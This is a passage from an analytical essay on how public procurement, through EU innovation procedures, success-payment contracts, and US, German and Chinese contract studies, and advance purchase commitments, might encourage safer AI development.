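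Article 31 lets the partners keep their work to themselves and limits what the buyer can pass on. Where a buyer has several partners, they conduct separate research, and the buyer may not show one partner's proposals to another without the first partner's permission. That permission must name the specific information, so a general waiver signed at the outset is not enough. Two AI developers could therefore work for the same ministry for years without learning anything about each other's safety methods, unless they bid together as a single partner.

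Pre-commercial procurement may spread more knowledge even though the firms compete. Under the Commission's model, the buyer publishes results and, after each phase, encourages efforts to make the competing products work together. The public buyer organises this, so it doesn't depend on the firms wanting to cooperate.

Naudé and Dimitri also advise a public body that buys AI this way to insist on ethical design methods in every phase, open the systems to outside scrutiny, and keep records that allow a later audit. They say it should give the firms access to data, since otherwise the few companies with huge datasets will have an advantage over smaller companies. As ways to check the final prototype, they mention outside auditors, rewards for people who find flaws, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

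### A contract that pays for success

The model in the 2021 paper starts with a firm deciding how much to spend on a project that may fail. If the firm spends *C*, the project succeeds with probability

*a*(1 − e^(−*bC*)).

The number *a* is the highest chance of success that any amount of money can buy, and *b* measures how quickly spending approaches that ceiling. Success brings the firm revenue of *R*, so its expected profit is

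*a*(1 − e^(−*bC*))*R* − *C*.

The first euro of research adds *abR* to expected revenue, and every further euro adds a little less. If *abR* is below 1, even the first euro loses money and the firm stays out. If it is above 1, the firm spends until the last euro only just pays for itself, which happens at

*C* = ln(*abR*)/*b*.

If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 per €1 million and *R* = €15 million, the first euro spent returns 0.5 × 0.1 × 15, or 75 cents, so the firm does no research.

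Now a public body offers a contract. It will pay the firm *p* if the project succeeds and a smaller sum *q* if it fails, and the firm keeps its revenue *R* from other customers. Since the firm receives at least *q* in either case, *q* works as push funding and the difference *p* − *q* as pull funding. Success is now worth *R* + *p* − *q* more to the firm than failure, so it spends

*C* = ln(*ab*(*R* + *p* − *q*))/*b*.

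If *p* − *q* is €15 million, the first euro brings back €1.50. The firm spends ln(1.5)/0.1, or about €4.05 million, and succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 17%. Other bonuses give these results:

| Bonus for success (*p* − *q*) | Research spending | Chance of success | Expected cost of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | none | none | none |
| €7.5 million | €1.2 million | 6% | €0.4 million |
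| €15 million | €4.05 million | 17% | €2.5 million |
| €30 million | €8.1 million | 28% | €8.3 million |

A bonus of up to €5 million has no effect, because the firm still would not expect to recover even its first euro of research spending. At €30 million, the public body can expect to pay slightly more than the firm spends on research. Between these amounts, the firm spends more on research than the public body can expect to pay, which is the effect claimed in the sunk-cost argument for procurement.

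The formula fits an innovation partnership better than pre-commercial procurement, although Naudé and Dimitri had both in mind. In pre-commercial procurement, the public body mostly pays for work done in each phase. A firm that succeeds gets a place in the next phase and a good position in a later tender, which it will value less than a bonus written into its contract.

### What the model assumes about ethics

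To account for ethics, Naudé and Dimitri assume that a firm's project has an "ethical level", which costs money to raise. A higher level makes the public body more likely to choose the firm. A firm with a level of zero gets no contract and earns nothing.

In the paper's formula, a euro spent on ethics raises the chance of technical success as much as a euro spent on ordinary research. It also raises the chance of selection, so a firm following the formula would spend its entire research budget on ethics. The trade-off the paper describes between the chance of selection and the cost arises only once ethics takes up that whole budget. The race models discussed earlier assume the opposite, that precautions slow a developer down.

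With a €15 million bonus and *q* = 0, the selected firm expects to gain a sixth of €30 million, or €5 million, and spends €4.05 million on research, which leaves €0.95 million. If the ethical requirements add a separate cost of more than this, the firm will turn the contract down.

The public body can fix the problem by raising the guaranteed payment, *q*. If it pays the firm an extra €2 million whatever the outcome, the firm can afford ethics work costing up to €2.95 million, and its research does not change. The 2021 paper concludes that only the difference between *p* and *q* matters for motivating the firm. That is true of how much research the firm does, but *q* also strongly affects how much safety work it can afford. A buyer who followed the paper and set *q* to zero might find no firm willing to accept a demanding safety standard.

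The model also assumes that the public body can observe the ethical level. Suppose the real work costs €0.8 million and a convincing but empty report costs €0.1 million. An honest firm expects a profit of €0.15 million, and a dishonest one expects €0.85 million if nobody finds out. Honesty is more profitable only if the public body catches more than about 83% of the empty reports before it awards the contract.

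Pre-commercial procurement has an advantage here over the single decision in the model, because its phases let a public body check the design, then test the prototype, then observe the system in use. Three independent checks that each caught 45% of the empty reports would be enough. But the checks may not be independent, because an agency that cannot tell good safety work from bad at the design stage will probably have the same trouble with the prototype.

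### A developer with a large market of its own

It is reasonable to assume that the firm in the example earns nothing without the contract, because it would not have started the project alone. The same assumption is badly wrong for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, because it has plenty of other customers.

If *a* and *b* stay the same but the firm's own revenue from success is €1 billion, the first euro of research raises its expected revenue by €50. Without a contract, the firm spends €39.1 million on research, has a 49% chance of success and expects a profit of €451 million. With the €15 million bonus, it spends only about €150,000 more on research, while the public body can expect to pay about €7.4 million.

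In the model, losing the contract means losing everything, so this firm would spend up to €458 million on ethics to win it. In reality, the firm would go ahead with the product without the contract, which is worth only €7.4 million to it. If the safety conditions applied to the product it sells to everyone and cut its private revenue by more than about 1.5%, the firm would do better to refuse the contract.

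A larger guaranteed payment could still cover the cost of a particular safety feature, but the public body would then pay the feature's full price and could not count on the firm being eager for the contract. This leaves a public body with little influence over the companies in the race that Naudé and Dimitri wanted to restrain in 2018.

The contract has much more effect on research that has no large private market. A small company or a university group might develop a tool for inspecting AI models and expect only a few customers. Its *abR* could well be below 1, and a modest bonus could determine whether the project goes ahead. The company would keep the rights and could also sell the tool to frontier developers. As with any payment for success, the difficulty would be defining in advance what the tool has to detect.

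### AI systems that public bodies have bought this way

Naudé and Dimitri describe three European projects. In one, called THALEA, five hospitals in different countries ran a pre-commercial procurement in 2015 and 2016 with EU funding. They wanted an AI-based telemedicine system that would work with the many devices in an intensive-care unit. As a result, a Dutch company, NewCompliance, developed its product for operating theatres. The company attracted venture capital and sold the product to hospitals in Europe and the United States.

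A group of Danish hospitals wanted robots that could drive themselves around a building and disinfect it with ultraviolet light. The Danish Market Development Fund sponsored the procurement, which ran from 2014 to 2017. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the winning company, Blue Ocean Robotics, had a finished product and sold it to hospitals around the world.

Between 2014 and 2016, the Dutch province of North Brabant paid for research into software to prevent traffic jams that start when one driver brakes suddenly and each driver behind brakes harder. The company Be-Mobile produced an application that combines live traffic data with vehicle speeds and advises drivers which road or lane to take.

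All three led to products that people use. But Naudé and Dimitri chose them as examples of success and did not compare the firms with similar ones that had no contract, so it is hard to tell how much of the research would have happened anyway. They also report no ethical standard that the firms had to meet. The projects show that public bodies can use the procedure to get useful AI products made, but provide little evidence about whether it makes AI safer.

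None of these projects involved a general-purpose model. Each dealt with a narrow task that the buyer understood well, such as disinfecting a hospital room. The projects also took two or three years, while AI companies now replace their leading models several times a year. A three-year procurement to make a particular language model safer would probably finish long after the developer had withdrawn that model. The procedure looks better suited to tools and test methods that remain useful when the model changes.

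More recent projects are using the innovation partnership. The Public Buyers Community's *Report on the use of Innovation Partnerships (IPs) EEA* refers readers to a separate resource on AI innovation partnerships, which the Commission's platform published in 2024.

### How often buyers use the procedures

Public bodies awarded 199 innovation partnership contracts between 2016 and 2023, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Innovation Partnerships (IP) Overview of TED Data 2016-2023* (2024). TED is the EU's online journal of public tenders. The contracts were worth more than €8.5 billion in total, or about €43 million each on average. That is roughly €1.1 billion a year, or about four cents of every €100 that Europe's public authorities spend. The trend was upward. Counting the contracts requires care because many buyers had mislabelled other kinds of purchase as innovation partnerships,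 and the overview had to exclude these.

An earlier edition, the Public Buyers Community's *Innovation Partnerships (IP) Overview of TED Data 2016-2022* (2023), found that 18 countries had used the procedure. More than 60% of the contracts included a small or medium-sized firm, and 40% of the money went to green or social purposes. These figures do not measure how many of the products worked.

Pre-commercial procurement is harder to count, partly because it falls outside the directives. Naudé and Dimitri wrote in 2021 that it was gradually spreading, but with only a small number of AI projects. The European Commission says the practice has proved successful since 2007, especially in helping start-ups win public customers, but wrote this in support of a bill to extend it.

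*Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025), by the EC Expert Group on innovation procurement, puts innovation procurement of all kinds at about 10% of public purchasing in Europe. The group's benchmark is 20%, including 3 percentage points for research. It attributes this benchmark to economists who have studied what a healthy economy needs, though a single figure for every country is bound to be rough. The group also puts research at 7.5% of US government purchasing in 2022, while the Commission gives 3% to 5% for other leading economies. The two are presumably counting different things, so comparisons with the US are uncertain.

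### Why buyers avoid them

*Pre-commercial procurement*, a resolution the European Parliament passed in 2009 by 587 votes to 12, already described the procedure as under-exploited.

The EC Expert Group on innovation procurement criticises the EU for trying to encourage innovation by adding procedures. The first directives, in the 1970s, offered two. Each time buyers proved too cautious, lawmakers added more, with the negotiated procedure and the design contest in 1993, the competitive dialogue in 2004 and the innovation partnership in 2014. Buyers who dislike risk kept using the old ones. In *Unlocking Innovation Through EU Public Procurement* (2025), Eva Vogt, general counsel of the German innovation agency SPRIND, likewise finds that buyers often fall back on ordinary tenders and choose by price alone. Agence Europe's *European Commission's evaluation of EU public procurement rules is mixed*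 reports that the Commission's own evaluation of the 2014 rules found they had produced many procedures but little real freedom to adapt or negotiate.

Legal uncertainty makes officials more cautious. The expert group notes that the directives already allow most of what an innovative buyer would want to do but do not explain how to do it lawfully. Officials who get it wrong may face a legal challenge, which they can avoid by buying the same product as last year. Governments have done little to change these incentives. Half of the EU's member states have no action plan for innovation procurement and three quarters have no target, in some cases because they are waiting for the EU to define the term.

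A lack of skills is a further obstacle. Wolf argues in *EU Innovation Act*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that buyers need staff who understand both the technology and the law, and a way to manage the risk of failure. He expects that many municipalities would need outside help and recommends joint purchasing platforms. For AI, the lack of skills is likely to be the most serious obstacle, because a clearer procedure would not teach municipal staff how to test a model.

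KOINNO, a German advisory body on innovative procurement, says that innovation partnerships are uncommon because the procedure is fairly new and the situation it is meant for seldom arises. Most of what a public authority needs is already on sale. This is surely part of the explanation, so 199 contracts in eight years is not in itself a failure. But it does not explain why Europe's public sector as a whole buys so little research.

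The expert group favors opening every purchase to new ideas instead of relying on special procedures. It cites South Korea, which requires public bodies to spend at least 20% of their purchasing budgets on certified innovative products. Such a quota guarantees sales, but the quality of the products depends on whoever certifies them. The European Commission's latest bills still rely on special procedures. They include a common procedure for buying research and, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, an "innovation challenge procedure" for products that do not yet exist.

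## What German, American and Chinese government contracts did to innovation

The disinfecting robots and other products that Naudé and Dimitri describe might have appeared without a public contract. The microchip industry, the usual historical example of an industry created by government demand, might also have developed without the US military's early purchases. To measure a contract's effect, researchers have to know what the winning firm would have done without it, which they can only estimate from other firms.

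Firms that win government contracts differ from firms that don't. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) shows this for China's facial-recognition industry. Companies that won contracts had released 23 software products on average before their first contract, while companies that never won one released 15 over the whole study period. Governments tend to pick able firms, which would have gone on innovating anyway. Simply comparing winners with other firms therefore attributes the effect of the firms' ability to the contracts.

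### German tenders that asked for innovation

In 2009 Germany clarified in law that agencies could consider innovation and lifetime costs when choosing a supplier. Traditionally, a town that wanted better street lighting would order a certain number of lamps of a certain type. Under the new rules it could state how bright the streets should be and how much less electricity the lamps should use, and let the bidders choose the technology.

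*Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar, 2018) used a survey of 3,410 German firms to study how public contracts affect innovation. About a fifth of the firms had won a public contract between 2010 and 2012, but only 103 had won one that included innovation work. These 103 earned 26.5% of their 2012 sales from products and services introduced or significantly improved in those three years. The share was 8.4% for firms with ordinary public contracts and 8.1% for firms with none.

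An innovation contract therefore seems to add about 18 percentage points, but the effect fell to 8.7 points when the economists accounted for firm size, innovation spending, the share of graduates on the staff and similar differences. More than half of the apparent benefit thus came from differences between the firms that win such contracts and those that don't. Some of the remaining 8.7 points may also come from such differences, since no survey captures everything that makes a firm good at innovating.

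Among several other methods, Czarnitzki and colleagues paired each winner with a similar firm, which gave an effect of 7.7 points. They also followed 1,310 of the firms over several years. Average sales of new products rose from €5.05 million before 2009 to €6.12 million afterwards among firms with innovation contracts, and fell from €4.43 million to €3.95 million among the rest. After adjustments, they estimated the gain from a contract at 52.5%. This is better evidence, because comparing a firm with its own past removes permanent differences between firms, though not temporary ones. A firm may have won a contract because it already had a promising product on the way. The survey covers contracts and new products over the same three years, so it doesn't show which came first.

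Ordinary public contracts had no detectable effect on sales of new products. If that is right, a government can't expect more innovation just because it buys more.

Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated that innovation contracts increased German firms' sales of new products by €13 billion in 2012, the best-known figure from this research. The average contract winner in their sample had sales of €30.8 million, and an extra 8.7% of that is about €2.7 million per firm. They multiplied this by the 4,868 German firms they estimated had won such contracts.

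The margin of error on the 8.7 points alone puts the estimate anywhere from about €6 billion to €20 billion. The calculation also assumes that the contracts raised the share of new products equally in large and small firms, although a few large firms probably account for much of the sales. More importantly, the €13 billion includes whatever the government itself paid for the new products. Czarnitzki and colleagues don't know how much that was, and they say it is unclear whether the contracts led private customers to buy anything extra. The Mannheim research institute ZEW stresses in *Public Procurement Can Speed up Innovation* that government spending did not rise significantly at the time, but agencies may have moved money from old products to new ones.

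Almost all of the gain came from products that were new to the firm but already available from someone else. For products new to the market, the estimated effect was 1.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Research grants were associated with higher sales of both kinds of product. The journal version, *Public Procurement of Innovation* (Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar, 2020), also concludes that public procurement mainly encourages small improvements.

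The economists attribute this partly to officials' fear of being blamed if a purchase fails. Officials also can't ask for a technology they have never heard of. A city's AI contract may therefore be a good way to make a supplier adopt a safety test that its competitors already use, but a research grant seems better suited to inventing a better test.

### How many requirements a tender can carry

A more recent German study, *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity* (Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer, 2026), followed 4,675 firms from 2012 to 2019 and compared each firm with itself over time. When a firm had recently won tenders awarded on price alone, it was 7 percentage points less likely to have introduced a new or improved product. Its sales of such products were 11.7% lower, and its sales of established products were 4.7% higher.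 The earlier study may have missed this because it grouped price-only contracts with ordinary contracts that rewarded quality.

Adding criteria besides price helped innovation, but only up to a point. Krieger and colleagues measured the criteria by counting the words in each list, which is crude but possible for thousands of tenders. Their rounded published coefficients imply that the best length is about six words. Even at that length, a firm innovates only about as much as it would have without winning a public tender, so the extra criteria seem to cancel the harm from price competition without adding a benefit. Depending on the measure of innovation, between 18.5% and 27.4% of the firms that won tenders with extra criteria faced lists longer than the best length.

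Krieger and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. A long list may just reflect a complicated purchase. They also had no data on technical specifications, where a buyer would normally put a compulsory safety feature. Still, the pattern is a reason to be careful with long checklists for AI suppliers. Firms have to spend time and money documenting that they meet each item, which may deter small firms from bidding.

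*Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, a June 2026 draft by Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, also links heavier exposure to public contracts with fewer products new to the market and more revenue from existing ones. The differences are small. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure goes with a drop of 0.20 percentage points in the introduction of such new products.

The closest parallel to buying for safety may be buying for the environment. In earlier work on green tenders, Krieger and a co-author found an average increase of 20 percentage points in environmental innovation. This large effect suggests that public buyers can steer firms towards a public aim. But it came from small and medium-sized firms, with no significant effect on larger ones. The tenders also had no significant effect on whether firms introduced cleaner production processes. Both limits would matter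 for AI, because frontier developers are large and much of what makes a model safe is in the process, such as how the developer tests it and who can get access to it before release.

### Open calls and narrow calls at the US Air Force

The strongest causal evidence comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which federal agencies pay small firms for applied research. For years, the Air Force invited proposals on very specific topics, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

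*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of call when they ran side by side. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award in the programme. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many could win. Firms that just missed the cut-off were nearly as good as those that just made it, so luck played a large part in which of them won. If the narrow winners later do much better than the narrow losers, the award is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

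The researchers tracked what happened to the firms until January 2023.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 11.4 points more likely | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | 12 points more likely | No significant effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely (weak evidence) |
| Highly original patent | 7 points more likely | No significant effect |
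| More SBIR awards | No significant effect | More likely (weak evidence) |

Open awards did better than conventional ones although they were smaller. The initial open award was about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional programme. Howell and colleagues suggest that a small award can have a large effect because it lets a young company show investors that a very big customer is interested. Conventional awards mostly led to more conventional awards, and officials were already worried about firms that depended on these research contracts and never sold a product to the armed forces or anyone else.

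Anduril, which makes military software and hardware, won an open award in 2019. This was its first contract with the US government, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in further contracts. The main results don't depend on this company, because they measure how many firms succeeded, not how much money each received.

The open calls' better results may partly reflect the firms they attracted. Almost 10% of their applicants already had venture capital, against about 2% in the conventional programme. Among the 507 firms that had applied to a conventional call before an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital largely disappeared in this group, so that effect may well depend on what kind of start-up applies. Howell and colleagues also found that, within the conventional programme,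 awards in more loosely worded topics led to more patents than awards in narrow ones, which reduced patenting.

These estimates have wide margins of error, and the researchers advise caution about the exact size of the effect on defence contracts. The estimates also track firms rather than technologies, so a later contract may have nothing to do with the original research. The team was not entirely independent, because one author worked for the Air Force and another had an unpaid position at the Department of Defense for the study.

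SBTC (2022), a group that represents small businesses, objected that an earlier draft did not compare the open calls with the successful traditional programme. The group has an interest in the matter because its members include the kind of firm that the traditional programme pays. The 2024 version estimates the effects of both programmes together and finds clear differences.

Policymakers seem to have been convinced before the final version appeared. Open topics accounted for $4.1 billion of awards across seven federal agencies between 2019 and 2021. In 2022, Congress required every part of the Department of Defense with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open call a year.

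### Prescribing safety without prescribing the product

The narrow topics in the Air Force study prescribed the product itself, and a firm that develops a coating for one purpose on one kind of aircraft may have little to sell to anyone else. A safety requirement can leave the choice of product open, so the study doesn't show that governments should avoid prescribing safety features. For example, an agency could invite any AI tool that helps maintenance crews, on condition that the tool warns them when it is unsure of its advice. The study includes no case of this kind, so it doesn't measure how much such a condition would discourage firms.

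The German street lights suggest that a tender can set strict requirements for the result and leave the method to the bidders. For example, a hospital buying software to detect strokes could require that a radiologist be able to check any alert within a minute. If it instead required a particular coloured overlay on the scan, it would exclude bidders with a better way to make alerts easy to check. As with payment for success, the buyer has to be able to measure the result.

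A buyer could also score proposals on safety. The Air Force evaluators scored them on technology, team and commercial potential. Adding a fourth score for safety would give firms a reason to compete on it while leaving them free to decide what to build. But if the evaluators can't recognise good safety work, they will give the highest safety scores to the best-written proposals.

Completely open calls have a disadvantage for a government that wants a specific piece of safety research, because firms choose the problem and will choose one with customers. This was an advantage in the Air Force programme, which aimed to find commercial technology that the military could use, but research without a commercial market needs more direction. A possible compromise is the US Department of Energy's approach of setting topics that cover a whole field, such as geothermal technology. Earlier research by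 Sabrina Howell found that the department's small-business grants had strong positive effects. "Ways to test AI agents before release" would be about as broad as those topics. It would direct firms towards safety and still leave room for methods that officials hadn't thought of.

### Police data and Chinese facial recognition

The Chinese study is the only one of the three about AI, and it concerns the data that a government can give a supplier in addition to money. A company that builds facial-recognition software for a Chinese police department often gets access to street-camera footage that it could not obtain otherwise. It can train an algorithm on the footage and then use what it has learned in a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store.

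Beraja and colleagues collected nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They used the government's software register to count each company's products. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have raised the problem of ability again, so they looked only at companies whose first contract came from a police or other public security agency. They call a contract "data-rich" if the agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer.

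Companies with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products over the following three years than companies with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20% on what they had released before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52%. Government work evidently did not crowd out work for private customers.

Companies with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already produced more software, so ability may still partly explain the result. But the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the contracts, and the result hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for these differences. They also checked whether data-rich contracts brought other advantages, such as more money, a wealthier local market or political connections. Excluding Beijing and Shanghai made no real difference, nor did excluding companies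 that worked for a government in their home province.

The weakest point is that the economists could not see what data the companies received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They also used a machine-learning model to sort the products into commercial and government software. Its median accuracy was only 72%, although stricter sorting gave similar results. A count of products is also a limited measure of progress, since a trivial program counts as much as an important one, but the result held when they counted only major releases. It seems likely that the data helped, but the exact figure of 1.9 is less certain.

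More companies bid for the data-rich contracts, and they bid lower, so they seem to have regarded the data as part of the payment. A government might therefore be able to use its data to influence AI developers, because a developer with plenty of money may still want data that only the state has. Naudé and Dimitri hoped that shared data would help small companies compete, but Beraja and colleagues warn that giving it to selected firms may discourage others from entering the market.

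The loss of privacy is more serious. In an earlier article, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) argue that the Chinese state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI, which may reduce privacy. The economist Matilde Bombardini, who commented on the research at a conference, credits it and a companion study with being the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI (Bombardini 2021, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*). *AI-tocracy*, which Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman wrote with Andrew Kao, links the state's purchases of facial recognition to political control.

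This is probably the clearest example of a public buyer steering AI towards its own ends. The police wanted to watch people, so companies became better at building surveillance systems, and some of that ability spread to shops. The same mechanism can serve good or bad purposes. A health ministry could use it to improve diagnosis, and a government worried about AI accidents could perhaps use it to improve testing, if it had useful data to offer.

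### The missing measure of safety

The three studies and the German papers from 2026 count sales, patents, investment, contracts and software releases, but none of them measures safety. A facial-recognition product that often identifies the wrong person adds as much to the Chinese total as one that rarely does. The studies support the view that a contract can increase innovation if it requires something new, leaves the firm some freedom or provides a scarce resource. They also show that the increase is in whatever the buyer rewards, which so far has mostly been modest improvements in Germany, products with both military and civilian uses at the Air Force, and surveillance in China.

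An agency could use the Air Force method to study safety directly. It would score proposals for AI systems, make awards down to a cut-off, and a few years later run the same safety tests on the products of applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost. It would need the losers' agreement in advance, perhaps as a condition of applying. The study would not be expensive compared with the awards, and it would replace much of the guesswork about whether safety conditions work.

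Comparing firms that narrowly won contracts with firms that narrowly lost them would work only in markets with many suppliers. Half of the firms in the main Air Force sample had no more than about five employees, and the Chinese companies whose first contracts came from public security agencies had an average capital of $26 million. Frontier developers are far larger, and there are too few of them for this comparison. Researchers will instead have to look at individual contracts and at what each developer changed to get or keep them.

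## Promising to buy in advance: microchips, airbags, vaccines and AI chips

A government can also influence a technology by being its first customer, either by ordering a product that almost nobody else wants yet or by promising to buy one that doesn't exist. American agencies ordered early microchips and airbags, aid donors promised to buy vaccines, and the British government has promised to buy AI chips. The airbag order comes closest to what Naudé and Dimitri have in mind, because the buyer wanted a safer product. The other cases help explain when an early purchase works and how much money it takes.

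### Microchips for missiles and the Moon landing

In 1962 the US federal government bought every integrated circuit, or microchip, that American firms sold. The figures in the table are from Richard Nelson, as reproduced in History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry. The column for other buyers is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Federal share |
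|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Two decisions account for much of the early demand for microchips. NASA announced in 1962 that its Apollo guidance computer would use Fairchild's chips, and the Air Force soon chose chips for its Minuteman II missile's guidance system. According to a historical study quoted in FedTech (2018), these decisions moved chips into large-scale production, and both were risky bets on a new technology.

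The split between the two programmes is less certain. FedTech repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. Even allowing for the chips NASA bought for equipment other than the Apollo computer, that share looks too high, at least by value. The Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. All federal chip purchases from 1962 to 1965 came to $111 million. The museum also says Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user by 1965.

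Chip prices fell very quickly. According to an account of the Apollo programme in *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, a thread on a computing forum, NASA paid $1,000 a chip in its first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969, when the chips also did more and failed less often. The thread is a weak source, and it gives a lower federal share for 1963 than Nelson does. But Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) listed a simple Fairchild chip at 99 cents, so there is no doubt that prices fell.

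The government paid high prices for chips while manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and lower prices then attracted other buyers. These buyers overtook the government in 1967, even though its purchases were still growing. The government had extraordinary influence because it was almost the only buyer for a few years, and it has never been in that position with AI.

### Airbags in government cars

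In the early 1980s, American car makers were reluctant to fit airbags. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, had to supply a fleet of 84,000 vehicles, and its head, Gerald Carmen, used this to press manufacturers for safer cars. When GSA asked for 5,000 cars with driver's-side airbags, General Motors opposed the requirement and only Ford bid.

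GSA made the purchase with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Ford supplied 5,000 Tempos from the 1985 model year, and the Department of Defense took another 300. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*, GSA later ordered 1,500 more in a $12 million contract, or $8,000 for each complete car.

The regulator also had airbags fitted to 539 state police cars, and it treated all these vehicles as a demonstration. It counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated and knew of none in which an airbag failed to inflate. Two airbags inflated without a crash, and nobody was hurt. Private buyers buying one car at a time could not have produced this evidence. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that the regulator had legal authority to run such projects as research and to encourage other fleet owners to order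 airbags.

Other fleet owners, including the insurers Allstate and State Farm, bought Tempos with airbags, and Ford began offering airbags to the public as an option. Campaigners for airbags credit the GSA order with starting the competition that eventually persuaded Chrysler to adopt them. But the campaigners had lobbied for the order themselves, and an obvious rival explanation is the rule that the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, signed in July 1984, which required every new car to have either a driver's airbag or automatic seat belts by 1989. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) uses that rule as the starting point for the government's estimate of lives saved.

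The rule probably did more than the purchase to spread airbags, since it covered every manufacturer. But manufacturers could have complied with belts alone, so the rule doesn't fully explain why they chose airbags. The record of 167 successful inflations and the fact that a competitor was already selling airbags may well have influenced that choice. The order was also tiny for Ford, which sold millions of cars. It worked because one manufacturer was willing, the feature was easy to describe, and Ford could sell it to everyone else too.

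### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product on set terms if someone develops it. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Drug companies had little reason to develop or make these vaccines for poor countries, which could not pay much for them. Around 2010, a group of donors committed $1.5 billion to change this.

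A promise to buy in advance addresses what economists call hold-up, in which a powerful buyer pushes the price down after a firm has spent money it can't recover. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models a donor that bargains with a vaccine company after the company has invested.

Suppose a company has to spend $400 million on trials and a factory to produce a vaccine, and no one has promised to buy the vaccine in advance. Each dose then costs $2 to make, and poor countries need 200 million doses. Once the factory exists, donors can offer $2.50 a dose, and the company will accept because that is more than the production cost. It earns $100 million above its production costs but loses $300 million overall. The company foresees this loss and never builds the factory.

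Now suppose the donors set aside $400 million beforehand and promise to add $4 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses. In return, the company agrees to sell all 200 million at a base price of $2.50. The company earns $500 million above its production costs, which covers the $400 million, and later doses stay cheap. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the same basic structure in the pneumococcal commitment, with a premium on the first doses in exchange for continued supply at lower prices.

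Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. That is $10 of donors' money per child and about $2,100 per life saved. These figures leave out the base price of the vaccines and count every vaccinated child as a result of the promise, though some children would have been vaccinated anyway, since rich countries were already using a vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of the 2020 paper, suggested checking how robust its estimates are. The vaccines clearly did a lot of good, but it is much harder to establish how much of that good was due to the promise.

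Critics have mostly attacked the design. A review by the Knowledge Portal on Innovation and Access to Medicines collects their objections. Companies may not believe that donors will pay years later. Donors have to fix the product's requirements, price and quantity in advance, and decide what to do if a better product arrives second. Politics may influence which diseases donors choose. The philosopher Jørn Sonderholm argued against the original proposal for such commitments in two papers.

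The size of the promise also depends on how far away the product is. If the company in the example has only a 50% chance of success, its expected earnings of $250 million no longer cover the $400 million. The donors would have to raise the premium fund from $400 million to more than $700 million. They would also have to describe the product years before anyone knew what it would look like. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design depends strongly on the product's stage of development. Most AI safety research would be a hard case in this respect, unlike the pneumococcal vaccine, which was an easy one.

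### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British AI minister told a House of Lords committee that the government would be a first customer for the country's AI chip companies. It would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence, once the companies reached a performance benchmark. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025) called this an advance market commitment.

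The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June. The money is part of £750 million for a new national AI supercomputer, and another £250 million for specialised chips is to follow. The department argued that many British companies would struggle to get beyond a prototype without credible early customers, because a few established suppliers dominate the market.

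The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a commitment to buy chips in advance as binding, with technical specifications agreed beforehand. The chips are for inference (running a model after it has been trained) and must outperform the best hardware now available.

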